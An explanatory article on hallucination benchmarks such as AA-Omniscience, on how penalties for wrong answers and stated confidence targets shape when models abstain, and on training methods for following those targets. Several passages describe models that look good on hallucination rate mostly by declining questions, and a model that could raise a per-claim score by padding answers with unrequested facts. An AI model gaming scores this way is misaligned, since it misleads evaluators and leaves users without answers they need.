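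No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. With an average of 1,000 questions per domain, an index near zero has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a narrow lead could be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues found little variation when they repeated the test ten times with some of the models, but those repeats don't measure the chance error from the choice of questions.

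Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. In the latest standings, from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new version than on the original, so an easier test can't explain the rise from 4.8.

Kalai and colleagues warned that specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis has since added its test, AA-Omniscience, to a headline score, the Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index removed three tests, including MMLU-Pro, and that AA-Omniscience was among the replacements.

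### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, had the lowest rate, at 26%. But its accuracy was only 16%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right. Leaving aside partly right answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus, even though Opus's hallucination rate was higher, at 48%.

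Haiku achieved its low rate largely by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues report that one model, which they don't name, attempted only 42% of the questions, while all the others attempted at least 65%. This was almost certainly Haiku, which gave clearly right or wrong answers to only 38%. To have attempted 65%, Haiku would have had to give partly right answers to more than a quarter of the questions.

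The rate can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose models P and Q each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% |
| Model Q | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 22% |

Both give 20 wrong answers, but Q's rate is much higher because it has fewer questions left to decline.

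In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the net score. Its accuracy therefore can't be above about 49%, so it must have declined, or only partly answered, roughly half the questions or more. That may suit a user who can look up the missing answers, but the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how often they would have to.

### Who decides what a wrong answer costs?

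Any penalty for a wrong answer is a value judgement, because a mistake in a pub quiz does little harm but a wrong drug dose can kill. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a stated confidence target still allows objective grading, even if the number is arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of their index might deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, which would lower the implied confidence target from one half to one third.

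The penalty can decide which model wins. The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the version 1.1 questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a wrong answer loses x points:

Fable's score = 68 − 22x

Carbon's score = 59 − 5x

Carbon leads by 8 points at the benchmark's penalty of 1, but Fable would lead at any penalty below about 0.5. This assumes that the models would give the same answers under a different penalty. Evaluators can let readers apply their own penalty by publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each stated target.

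### Do models follow a target in the prompt?

Stating a target is useful only if the model responds to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of their proposal, includes a case study of four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four abstained more as the target rose. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, however, each scored lower than it would have by abstaining on everything.

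Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the target, but an evaluator who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that they were following the rule.

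Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain this failure. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was right, stated the target, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A model that followed the rule loosely, with its chance of answering rising gradually around the target, could score 0.22. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger ones.

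Wording also matters for larger models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with a prompt that had worked for GPT-4o. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at targets below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a target of 100%. With the most effective wording, Gemma abstained more often as the target rose. A benchmark that uses only one wording might therefore underestimate how well a model can follow targets.

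Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that asks for a confidence score, states the points for each outcome, and lists principles such as truthfulness and humility. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, the prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 56% and the error rate among its answers from 53% to 36%. Accepting only the model's most confident answers, at the same coverage, gave a lower error rate of 32%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt did better than this confidence cutoff.

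Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. The fourth column below shows when a model that maximized its points would answer.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Should answer if its chance of being right is | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | above 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | above 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | above 99.4% | 42.5% |
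| +1 | −1 | +40 | never high enough | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining made the model more selective, but it still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it could have given, even though the best policy was to always abstain. Announced payoffs can therefore make a model more cautious without making it adopt the best policy.

### Training one model to follow many targets

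Earlier attempts to train a model to follow targets mostly failed. He and colleagues point out that *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, while Wu and colleagues put varying targets in the prompt of a single model and found that it ignored them. They trace that failure to a step in the training method, called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the method samples several responses and adjusts their rewards:

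adjusted reward = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation

Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1 and −9. In both cases the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1, so the model gets the same training signal whatever the target. The size of the penalty can affect the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

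He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation. Because penalties near t = 1 would then dominate training, they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is the same for every outcome at a given target, so it doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They trained Qwen3-4B with targets drawn from across the range 0 to 0.9. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers given increased from about 68% to 81%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary training.

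The model clearly responded to the target, but 81% is still below 90%. The researchers also measured how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. These are the shortfalls in percentage points:

| | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, target training | 30B, ordinary training | 30B, target training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions pooled | 4.9 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
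| AA-Omniscience | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The larger model's pooled result looks almost perfect, but its answers on SimpleQA Verified missed the target by almost as much as they did after ordinary training. A user who relied on the pooled figure would trust the model too much on obscure facts.

He et al. also compared their method with training a model to state its confidence and then applying the target as a threshold outside the model. The outside threshold scored better overall with the 4B model but worse with the 30B model. The two 30B models had similar risk-coverage curves. Moon found that an outside threshold can fail when the questions change. At a target of 0.75, a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA than the prompt with the "I abstain" line.

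Moon's own training experiment, on OLMo 3 7B, was less successful. A model trained at only two targets didn't respond consistently to other targets, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt included one extra line. A version trained at four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose, but its decisions often didn't match the rule it was trained to follow. He et al. trained on a wider range of targets, which may explain part of the difference, though the experiments also used different models and methods.

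### Long answers and agent tasks

Even a short reply can be hard to classify. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet. The grader must count the reply as an abstention, although a user might find it helpful.

Long answers make the problem worse because they combine many claims. Kalai and colleagues' framework can treat a response with any falsehood as an error, but they say it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 36%, so at a target of 0.5 the model should decline to write it, even though it would contain only one mistake on average. If evaluators score each claim separately, a model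 can raise its total by adding easy facts that nobody asked for.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t. It could leave out a doubtful date, or write "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September". A grader would then have to judge how useful the vaguer answer is, which reintroduces the subjective scoring that a simple penalty avoids.

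In agent tasks, it can be unclear whether the model has abstained. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved evidence. When the evidence was neutral and the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points. But the insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, and if the model replied that it couldn't, the researchers counted that as an abstention. They acknowledge that the increase may reflect that request as much as the user's pressure.

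SWE-bench scores a coding agent by whether its changes pass a set of tests, so an agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a faulty fix. Penalizing faulty fixes would give the two different scores, but this works only if the agent stops before changing anything. For example, if a customer-service agent cancels a flight and then says it can't book the replacement, scoring the task as an abstention would ignore the harm already done.
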